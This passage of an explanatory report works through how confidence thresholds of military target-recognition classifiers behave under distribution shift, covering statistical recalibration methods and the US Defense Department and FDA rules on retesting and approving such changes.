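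Restoring 84% coverage requires lowering the threshold. The system then declares 99% of the easy images and gets 3% of those wrong, and it declares about 78% of the hard images and gets 25% of those wrong. Wrong declarations make up 14.5% of all images, so the selective error is 0.145 / 0.84, or about 17%.

| Per 10,000 images in theater A | Range threshold | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
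| Declared | 5,650 | 3,600 | 8,400 |
| Passed to the operator | 4,350 | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| Wrong declarations | 477 | 78 | 1,447 |
| Abstention rate | 43.5% | 64% | 16% |
| Selective error | 8.4% | 2.2% | 17% |

A threshold slightly below the higher one would still meet the 5% limit and send operators fewer images, but always more than the 4,350 they receive now.

The lower threshold reduces the operators' workload and returns the abstention rate to exactly its range value, but about 970 (35%) of the system's 2,750 additional labels are wrong. If operators have time for only 1,600 images, the unit would do better to leave the other 2,750 in a queue marked "unreviewed".

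Using a separate threshold for each kind of scene reduces the conflict, and some mine-hunting systems do this for each kind of seabed. With the lower threshold on easy images and the higher one on hard images, theater A would have 40% coverage and a selective error of 3.5%.

### Matching score quantiles without labels

A unit can restore coverage without labeling images by setting the threshold at the 16th percentile of scores from the theater, as engineers did with scores from the range. With 1,000 independent images, coverage will usually be within about 2.3 percentage points of 84%.

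This also restores the selective error if the new conditions have moved the scores without changing their order or the answers, as when a sensor lowers every score by 0.05. Rabanser and Papernot point out that a unit that has already fixed its coverage gains nothing from a recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order, because the system accepts the same images. Histogram binning, which divides the scores into a few ranges and gives every image in a range the same new score, may even make the results worse. If the threshold falls on a range with 500 images and the target coverage allows only 200 of them, the system has to choose those 200 at random.

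In theater A, matching quantiles produces the 17% error in the table because the images themselves are harder. In theater B, where a new enemy vehicle resembles a known one, coverage has barely changed, so matching quantiles would raise the threshold very slightly and leave the selective error at about 9%.

### A guarantee from labels gathered in the theater

Restoring the selective error usually requires labeled images from the theater. Selection with guaranteed risk, Geifman and El-Yaniv's method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, needs m such images, an error limit, and a permitted probability δ that the guarantee fails. It searches for a threshold in log₂ m steps, much as the ten-threshold detector does for coverage, but calculates an upper bound b on the selective error at each step. If b is below the limit, the search moves to a lower threshold, and otherwise to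 a higher one.

If n images pass a threshold and k of the answers are wrong, b is the error rate at which a sample of that size would have only a small chance of containing k errors or fewer. It is the value that solves

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / (number of steps)

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set a threshold this way with about 5,000 labeled CIFAR-10 photographs and δ = 0.1%. With a 1% error limit, the chosen threshold gave 78.6% coverage and a selective error of 0.92% on fresh photographs. With a 5% limit, coverage rose to 96%.

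A unit in theater A would need a large sample too. Suppose it has 1,000 labeled images and sets δ at 5%. At the higher threshold, about 360 images pass and 8 of them are wrong. The observed error is 2.2%, but the bound is 5.1%, just over the limit. With 2,000 labeled images, the bound at the same threshold falls to about 4.1%.

The search always returns a threshold, even if none meets the limit. In that case the guarantee applies only to the reported bound, which may be far above the limit, so the unit has to compare the two. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates the theorem as a guarantee that the error will not exceed the limit, which assumes that some threshold meets it.

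Skipping the bound and trusting a small sample is risky. At the range threshold in theater A, a unit that checks 20 declarations has a 17% chance of finding no errors, even though 8.4% of all declarations are wrong.

Calculations of this kind don't protect against a biased sample, because they assume that the labeled images are independent draws from the images the system will process. Analysts may find vehicles in the open easiest to identify. If they label only these easy images in theater A, the lower threshold will appear to give an error of 3%, well within the limit, when the true figure is 17%. Labeling more easy images would make the 3% look more certain without correcting it.

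### Reusing range labels when only the inputs change

Gathering 2,000 labels in a theater may take a long time, but labels from the range can sometimes replace them. This works under covariate shift, which means that some kinds of image have become more or less common, but an image of a given appearance is as likely as before to show a tank. Each range image x then receives a weight:

w(x) = frequency of such images in the theater / frequency on the range

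An engineer estimates the selective error in the theater by adding up the weights of the wrong declarations on the range and dividing by the total weight of all declarations there.

In the move to theater A, easy images have a weight of 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 and hard ones a weight of 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5. With the range threshold, the estimate is

(0.0152 × 0.375 + 0.012 × 3.5) / (0.76 × 0.375 + 0.08 × 3.5) = 8.4%

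which is the error that theater A produces. An engineer who knew the share of wooded scenes could repeat this for other thresholds and choose a stricter one before the first flight.

Weighting reduces the effective number of images in the sample, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, estimate with the rule of thumb (Σw)² / Σw². For the 1,000 range images in this example, this gives 390, because the 200 hard images carry 70% of the weight. Formal guarantees can be more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small group has a weight of about 21 and everything else about 0.99. A guarantee that depends on the largest weight effectively shrinks the calibration set by a factor of 21, even though the group makes up only about 1% of the new data.

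Tibshirani and colleagues developed their weights for conformal prediction, which gives a list of possible answers instead of one. For a classifier, a simple version works like this:

1. For each labeled image in the calibration set, calculate how poorly the true class fits, for example as one minus its softmax fraction.
2. Find the level that 95% of these values do not exceed, with a small correction for the sample size.
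3. For a new image, list every class whose value is at or below that level.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration set, the list has at least a 95% chance of containing the true class. The weighted version counts each calibration image in proportion to w when finding the 95% level, which preserves the guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are correct.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted intervals on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise. The intervals should contain the true noise level 90% of the time. After they changed the mix of test conditions, unweighted intervals contained the true level only 82.2% of the time. With the correct weights the figure was 90.8%, and with weights estimated from unlabeled data it was 91.0%.

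A recognition system could use this method by declaring a class when the list has exactly one entry and abstaining otherwise. But the 95% applies to all images, not just the declared ones. If the system declares 56.5% of the images and every list that lacks the true class has a single entry, the selective error is 0.05 / 0.565 = 8.8%.

To estimate the weights, Tibshirani and colleagues train a second classifier to distinguish new data from old. If the classifier gives an image probability p of being new, the image's weight is p / (1 − p). This worked with five measurements per airfoil, but it may fail with whole images. The classifier might be able to recognize range images from the ground alone. Then p would be close to zero for every range image, and the weights would be mostly noise.

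When one known factor causes the whole change, such as the share of wooded scenes, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest simplifying the calculation by basing the weights on that factor alone. This assumes that woods in the theater look like woods on the range. Weighting cannot help with the new vehicle in theater B, because the range data contain no images of it to weight.

### Why unlabeled images cannot guarantee an error rate

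Weighting by appearance is correct only under covariate shift. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also covers label shift, in which class proportions change but each class looks the same. The weights then depend on class instead of appearance, and the two assumptions can lead to very different error estimates from the same images.

Suppose a system declares a tank whenever an image looks like one and abstains otherwise. Suppose also that 90% of tanks and 10% of trucks look like tanks to the system. The test range has equal numbers of tanks and trucks, so half of the images look like tanks, and 10% of the declarations are wrong. In the theater, only 18% of the images look like tanks.

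Under covariate shift, each of those images is still 90% likely to show a tank, so the selective error remains 10%. Under label shift, the drop means only one vehicle in ten is a tank. Half of the declared images then show tanks and half show trucks, so the selective error is 50%. The images, the scores and the 82% abstention rate are the same in both cases.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even complete knowledge of the labeled range data and the unlabeled theater data is not enough to determine accuracy in the theater. That also requires an assumption about how the data changed, strong enough to fix how likely each label is for each image. For example, if an enemy replaces 100 tanks with 100 perfect decoys, no pixel or score changes, but 100 right answers become wrong.

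Estimates without labels can still be useful. Garg and colleagues choose a score so that the share of range images below it equals the classifier's error rate on the range. They estimate the new error rate as the share of new images below that score. Across several kinds of shift, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. It could help a unit decide where to gather labels first, but it would miss a change like the one to decoys.

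### Updating the threshold as feedback arrives

If a unit keeps learning the true answers, it can adjust the system continuously. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for conformal prediction. Let α be the permitted share of lists that lack the true answer, and αₜ the value the method uses for case t. After each case,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

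where errₜ is 1 if the list lacked the true answer and 0 if it didn't. With α = 5% and γ = 0.005, the step size in their experiments, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.00475, which makes later lists longer. Each success raises it by 0.00025, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

For any sequence of data whatsoever, the average miss rate over T cases differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

If the method starts at 5%, this limit is 19 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.9 points after 10,000. The guarantee covers an average over time, so a bad week followed by an overcautious one can still satisfy it.

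Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock price volatility, aiming for 90% of the intervals to be correct. The actual share, averaged over about two years at a time, stayed close to that target even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed method failed. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives limits for shorter periods without requiring knowledge of the shift's size. Both methods need the true answer after every case. Stock traders have it the next day, but a military unit rarely does.

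Automatic updates also let an enemy influence the threshold. An enemy could park old, easily recognized vehicles where the unit will confirm them, so that a long run of correct identifications relaxes the threshold before a new vehicle appears.

Automatic quantile matching is even easier to exploit because it does not check any answers. Suppose 30% of the images in a theater show wrecks and scrap that belong to no listed class and score lower than every real vehicle. A threshold that rejects the lowest 16% will reject only scrap. The system will declare every real vehicle, however doubtful, and the remaining scrap, which makes up 14% of all images. If it is right about 90% of the real vehicles, the selective error is (0.07 + 0.14) / 0.84 = 25%.

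A unit can limit the damage by capping how far the threshold may move without a person's approval. It can also test each proposed threshold on a fixed set of labeled images that the enemy could not have influenced.

### Fog and the limits of recalibration

Recalibration can also mean correcting the scores to match the true chance of being right. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues tested this on a detector trained on city road scenes. They used isotonic regression, which maps old scores to new ones with a curve that never slopes downward. They fitted the curve on clear-weather images, then tested the detector on scenes with simulated fog.

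In the study, a detection's confidence should equal the overlap between its box and the real object. The table gives the average gap between confidence and overlap for groups of detections with similar confidence. It also gives a detection error from 0 to 100 that combines missed objects, false detections and inaccurate boxes.

| Road scenes | Confidence gap before | Confidence gap after | Detection error before | Detection error after |
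|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 20.3 | 9.0 | 57.2 | 56.8 |
| Fog | 18.5 | 10.0 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Recalibration nearly halved the confidence gap in fog, but the detector was still much worse at finding and locating objects than in clear weather. The improvement was also mostly in averages. For individual detections, the typical difference between confidence and overlap in fog fell only from 22.3 to 21.2.

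Kuzucu and colleagues also show that recalibrating on the wrong data can be worse than doing nothing. For a detector of everyday objects, the gap between confidence and the share of correct detections was 12.8 points. A correction fitted on images from the same collection reduced it to 1.3, but one fitted on a different collection raised it to 14.2. In another test, thresholds tuned on a different set of road scenes raised the detection error from 57.2 to 60.3.

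A correction also depends on how engineers define a correct detection. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) concerns infrared images from drones, in which people can be so small that box overlap no longer measures correctness reliably. If engineers train a detector's confidence to match that overlap, rescaling the scores afterward will not correct them.

Any rule that weighs false alarms against missed objects works badly when the detector's probabilities are inaccurate. Taylor and colleagues propose that a user state how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one missed object. The detector should then keep a box if its probability of being real is at least 1 / (1 + λ). For λ = 10, the cutoff is 9.1%. In real fog, about 17% of the boxes with probabilities near that cutoff were real, so the rule was discarding objects the user would have wanted to see.

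### Resetting, retraining, restricting use or withdrawing

The right response depends on what has changed, so the unit should label a random sample of images from the theater before choosing one. Until then, it can send every image to an operator while the software runs in the background and stores its scores.

| What the labeled sample shows | Response |
|---|---|
| Scores have moved together, but the answers are as accurate as before | Reset the threshold by matching quantiles |
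| Familiar conditions occur in new proportions | Reset it with weighted range labels, or use a threshold for each condition |
| Errors are concentrated in one terrain, viewing angle or vehicle type | Restrict use, and send those images to operators |
| Errors are common everywhere, but the images are clear enough for people to identify the objects | Retrain, then set a new threshold |
| No threshold meets the error limit at useful coverage, and retraining is impossible or has failed | Withdraw the system from that theater |

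Restricting use works only if the unit can recognize the problem condition without the classifier, which is easier when the condition is a type of terrain than when it is a new vehicle.

Retraining can fix errors that no threshold can. For losses due to shift, Rabanser and Papernot recommend domain adaptation, which trains a network to adjust to new conditions. But the old threshold has not been tested on the retrained network. Taylor and colleagues kept their detector unchanged partly because further training would have invalidated every calibration. A team that retrains six times in five days, as Project Maven's did, would need six new thresholds. It would also have to set them using images kept out of training, or the measured error rates would be too low.

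In some theaters, no threshold is good enough. Shaya's radar network, for example, would have to abstain on at least 76% of the images in new scenes to meet a 5% error limit, even with perfect scores. Detectors can have a similar problem with missed objects. Taylor and colleagues found that between 11% and 18% of the objects in their road scenes received no box, even with a minimum score of 0.001, so no threshold can reduce the miss rate below that share.

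A unit should decide the minimum coverage that makes the system worth using before anyone sees the results. This makes it harder to relax the error limit later to shorten a long review queue. At 36% coverage in theater A, the software would save operators about a third of their work, which may justify keeping it if there are enough people to review the other 6,400 images in every 10,000. If there are only enough to review 1,600, the unit needs more operators or fewer images.

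## When a changed threshold or theater requires new testing and approval

A unit that changes a threshold, or takes an unchanged one to a new theater, may be using the system in a way that nobody has tested or approved. In the United States, two Department of Defense documents largely determine what must happen next. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI systems, in which trained users try a system under realistic conditions. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is a directive on weapons that can act partly or wholly without an operator. Neither specifies how large a threshold change requires a new test.

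### Which systems the rules cover

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labeled examples, so it covers the usual kind of recognition system. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. A system that used a generative model to name vehicles in drone video would fall outside the manual, even if it did the same job as a supervised system with the same threshold.

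The directive covers only weapon systems, so it would not apply to recognition software on an unarmed surveillance drone. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find and identify them first. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without an operator.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, where an operator selects every target, the threshold determines which labels the operator sees. In an autonomous weapon that attacks whatever it declares to be a tank and refers only doubtful objects to an operator, the threshold determines which targets no person checks. In theater A of the worked example, lowering the threshold to restore the abstention rate seen on the test range added about 970 wrong labels per 10,000 images. A semi-autonomous weapon would show those labels to an operator, but an autonomous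 one could fire on the mislabeled objects.

Only autonomous weapons need approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials, and the directive exempts several types. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, if an operator supervises them and the targets are equipment rather than people. These weapons still need testing, even though they skip the senior review. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for this exemption today.

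*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone or missile that strikes. Under that definition, a platform like Maven Smart System would need a senior review if it began selecting targets for attack without an operator.

### Testing after a change

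The manual requires programs to plan for changes before they put a system into use.

- The program manager must write criteria that will trigger new operational testing after fielding.
- The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or environment that may require more testing. It must also list the performance measures that testers will need to check again as sensors, data and threats change.
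- Test organizations must enable "timely detection of data drift", meaning changes in the data the system receives.
- They must also support ways of controlling the fielded system, such as automatic alerts, automatic shutdown, or a return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

For a selective classifier, a safer mode could mean using a stricter threshold or sending every image to an operator. Returning to an earlier version helps if a software update caused the problem, but the earlier model may do no better if new terrain caused it. When reverting, the unit would also have to restore the earlier model's threshold.

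The manual leaves each program to decide what triggers new testing. It sets no minimum change in the abstention rate and no deadline for detecting a change, so one program could order new tests when the rate moves by five percentage points, while another waits for twenty.

None of its procedures mentions abstention or a confidence threshold. The test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and the manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct classifications that a model makes on a dataset. An abstention may not count as a classification, so testers could leave it out or treat it as a failure, a choice that makes a large difference in the worked example.

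| Accuracy measure | Range | Theater A | Theater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared images only | 96.8% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| All images, with abstentions as failures | 81.3% | 51.7% | 76.8% |

The top row doesn't show the extra work that theater A creates for operators. Theater B looks much better than theater A in the bottom row, although B's declared labels are slightly less reliable.

Precision for tanks is the share of "tank" declarations that are right, or one minus the selective error for that class. Recall is the share of real tanks that the system names as tanks. Recall falls both when the system abstains on a tank and when it calls a tank a truck, so a report needs the abstention rate as well as precision and recall to distinguish the two.

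For both kinds of weapons, the directive says that after the initial operational test, "any further changes to the system will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E" (verification and validation, and testing and evaluation). This is to confirm that the changes have not degraded critical safety features. The rule makes no exception for small changes, but the Pentagon's operational test office directs this work, and the word "appropriate" leaves its extent open.

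The rule is stricter for a new operating state, such as a mode in which a weapon can fire without an operator's consent. The test office may order more tests of that state, and a change in how the system can move between states may lead to a new operational test of the whole weapon. Moving a threshold probably doesn't create a new operating state, because it changes how often the system refers an image to an operator, not whether it can.

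The service that owns the weapon must also monitor "when changes to the system design or operational environment require additional T&E". A new theater can therefore require more test and evaluation even if the software has not changed.

The directive requires something close to abstention, though it doesn't mention confidence scores. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intends, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Shaya's proposed rule of sending radar images from unfamiliar angles to an analyst would fit this requirement well. The directive also states that reducing failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target, so a weapon that abstained on everything would not be acceptable.

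### Testing every theater in advance

In principle, testers could avoid many of these problems by covering future theaters from the start. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which sets the Department of Defense's general rules for operational testing, requires tests to cover the full range of relevant natural and man-made environments and the threats that the program expects during the system's life.

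Suppose a recognition system has to name 40 vehicles in four kinds of terrain, at four viewing angles and in three kinds of weather. That makes 1,920 combinations. If each one needs 59 images without an error, as each seabed type did in mine hunting, testers would need more than 113,000 images.

Testers will therefore want to reuse earlier results, and the manual tells them to use all relevant data as fully as possible. But pooling results can hide a failure in a new theater. Suppose testers checked 1,000 declarations on the range and found 32 errors, then checked 200 in theater B and found 19. The combined error rate is 51 out of 1,200, or 4.3%, which meets the 5% limit, although the rate in theater B alone is 9.5%.

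The instruction requires testers to review whether later hardware or software changes affect data they have already accepted. The same review should cover changes in terrain and enemy equipment, which can make old results just as misleading.

### Who must approve the change

An autonomous weapon without an exemption needs approval twice. The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

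A modified version of an approved weapon must go through both reviews again if it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval and differs "substantially" from the original in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. Retraining changes the algorithm, a move from desert to jungle changes the environment, and striped paint on Russian trucks is a countermeasure. The directive doesn't define how large a difference must be to count as substantial.

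It is also unclear whether this rule covers an unmodified weapon in a new theater. A weapon with the same software and threshold might not count as modified, and so need no new review, or the new intended environment might itself count as a modification. Under either reading, the directive separately requires combatant commanders, who control US forces in each region, to use weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval. Using a weapon in a jungle would violate that requirement if its approval covers only desert terrain and a list of vehicles, but the requirement has little effect if the approval covers "land warfare".

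In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing and monitoring requirements, so a service would still have to test the changed weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole.

There seem to be no public precedents that might show how officials interpret "substantially". Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. After the directive's 2023 revision, DefenseScoop reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the review.

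### The rules in December 2026

The directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. No updated version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is the latest one known.

The memorandum calls for both faster adoption of AI and rigorous testing, so it is unclear from it whether the new directive will make retesting easier or harder to avoid. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Democrats in Congress fear the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human involvement. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI by early October, though some of these may be classified.

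The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor would need that approval to send a retrained recognition model to a drone unit. The memorandum doesn't mention thresholds, but a new threshold should also count as a material change because it can change a system's output as much as a new model can.

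Responsibility for unmanned systems is also moving. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for them. In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, and that Congress must authorize its creation.

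The current directive assigns monitoring to the military departments, Special Operations Command, and defense agencies and field activities. If the new command comes to own drones, a revised directive will have to specify who monitors them. Otherwise the command could change thresholds in the field while an Army or Navy office remained responsible for noticing the effects.

The operational test office has fewer people to oversee such changes. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by a congressional watchdog. Officials said that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. The surveyed projects included target recognition.

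### Four changes to the same system

The table applies the US rules to four changes in a weapon's recognition system. The middle column summarizes the texts, and the right-hand column is inference.

| Change | What the US texts require | What seems reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold moved within the tested range | Appropriate testing, as the test office directs | Recalculate both rates from stored test scores, with no new senior review |
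| Threshold moved outside the tested range | Appropriate testing, as the test office directs | Test the new declarations and the operators' workload. Hold a new senior review if an autonomous weapon would attack many more objects unchecked |
| Same threshold in a new theater | Monitoring for changes that require more testing, and use consistent with earlier tests and approval | Send every image to operators until a labeled sample from the theater is ready |
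| Retrained model | Appropriate testing, and a new senior review if an autonomous weapon's algorithms differ substantially | Set a new threshold, then test on images the developers have not seen |

A threshold change within the tested range can be quick to check. If testers kept the score and true label of every image, they can calculate coverage and selective error at any threshold without another flight. But they can't tell from those records how well operators would cope with a different number of abstentions. A team that handled 1,600 abstentions per 10,000 images during the test may start approving labels carelessly when it receives 4,350. A threshold should count as tested only if operators have worked with the number of abstentions it produces.

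Stored scores may also provide evidence about a threshold outside the approved range, but that evidence can be limited when the threshold is very high. If only 50 test images pass the threshold and the system is right about all of them, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the selective error is below 5.8%, which doesn't establish that it meets a 5% limit.

The rules depend most on monitoring when the threshold and software stay the same. A program office that moves a threshold or installs a new model knows it has made a change and can order a test. When a unit flies to a new region, someone has to notice that the old tests no longer apply. Since the abstention rate may not reveal a change like the one in theater B, the move itself should trigger new testing and approval, as should any report of new enemy equipment.

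For retrained models, the manual requires a test plan to describe when and how often developers train them, what testing each version needs, and how the versions differ. It also requires an independent test set that shares no images with the training data and that developers never see. Frames that analysts correct in the field therefore can't be used for both training and testing, and a program like Maven would have to set some aside for testers before sending the rest to developers.

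### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators face a similar problem, because a hospital's software may need adjustment after they have approved it. Since late 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorize a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

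A plan can also allow different versions of a device at different hospitals. For example, a plan for software that looks for bleeding on brain scans might let each hospital choose a threshold within set limits after testing it on a specified number of local scans. A threshold outside those limits would generally need a new application.

A military authority could approve a recognition system in the same way. In the worked example, the approval might have these terms:

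- The unit may use any threshold between the one from the range and the higher one tried for theater A.
- The approval applies to listed sensors, viewing angles, terrain and vehicle types.
- Each week, people check 200 random declarations. If they find 12 or more errors, the system stops declaring targets and sends every image to operators.
- The unit may not let abstentions exceed the number its operators can review.
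- The approval expires after 90 days, or as soon as intelligence reports a new enemy vehicle.

Britain's rules support including a limit on workload. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the UK's Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024 sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight". A unit probably could not meet that standard if its operators received more images than they could examine, even if the system's declared labels were accurate.

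Under these terms, the unit could raise the threshold immediately in theater A if it had enough people to review the extra images. In theater B, the weekly check would have to detect the problem.

The expiry date would protect theater B much less than the weekly check. If the unit processes 2,000 images a day, the system makes about 157 wrong declarations daily. A check at the end of the first week would probably catch the problem after about 1,100 wrong declarations. If the unit skipped every check and relied on the expiry date, the system would make about 14,000 before the approval expired. An expiry date is still useful because it ends the approval even if people have stopped checking, and someone then has to confirm that the list of enemy vehicles is up to date.

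The approval also has to specify what happens after a false alarm. Each weekly check has about a 3% chance of giving one, so the chance of at least one over 13 weeks is about 33%. If every failure led to a full retest, commanders would soon look for ways around the checks. Requiring a full retest only if a second sample of 200 also fails would reduce this problem. A healthy system would have about a 1% chance of failing two in a row during the 13 weeks, while the system in theater B would fail both about 92% of the time. Operators would review every image until the second result arrived.

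### Independence and speed

One objection is that such approvals could weaken independent testing. Officials would examine the plan once, and the people responsible for the program would then judge whether each later change complied with it. The manual already lets program managers write the criteria that trigger new tests. A manager under pressure to keep a system in use has a reason to set those criteria loosely.

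Repeated testing also gives a poor system more chances to pass. Suppose a team retrains a model six times, every version has a true selective error of 6%, and a version passes if a fresh sample of 1,000 declarations contains no more than 50 errors. Each version has about a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 50%. An outside tester should therefore see every attempt, including failed ones.

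The FDA's system is more independent than this objection suggests, because the regulator reviews the limits and the test protocol before any change takes place. The Pentagon's operational test office could do the same for major weapon programs and others on its oversight list, since it already approves their operational test plans. But the office has about half its former staff and may struggle to review plans for many small drone programs, most of which may not be on its list.

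Others object that formal retesting is already too slow for war. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force as saying it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance meant to reform the lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons. CSIS notes that Russia is learning from autonomous drones it already uses in Ukraine, and argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture".

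Delaying approval can put people at risk, because even an unreliable recognition system may save lives at a base with no other defense against incoming drones. But labeling a sample can be quick. If an analyst needs one minute per image, five analysts can label 2,000 images in less than seven hours, and that number was enough to set a threshold for theater A. Finding out what doubtful objects were, booking a test range and obtaining senior approvals can take far longer. The need for speed is therefore a better argument against repeating the whole process for every threshold change than against checking a sample from the theater. CSIS itself recommends systematic evaluation after missions and more experiments in exercises.

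Advance approval works for changes that testers can examine beforehand, such as a stricter threshold or a larger share of wooded scenes. It cannot cover a vehicle that nobody has photographed, and it should cover retraining only if each new model must pass an independent test before use. If a commander needs the system before that test is complete, a short written waiver that names the missing evidence and sets an expiry date would be safer than an approval that covers any theater.
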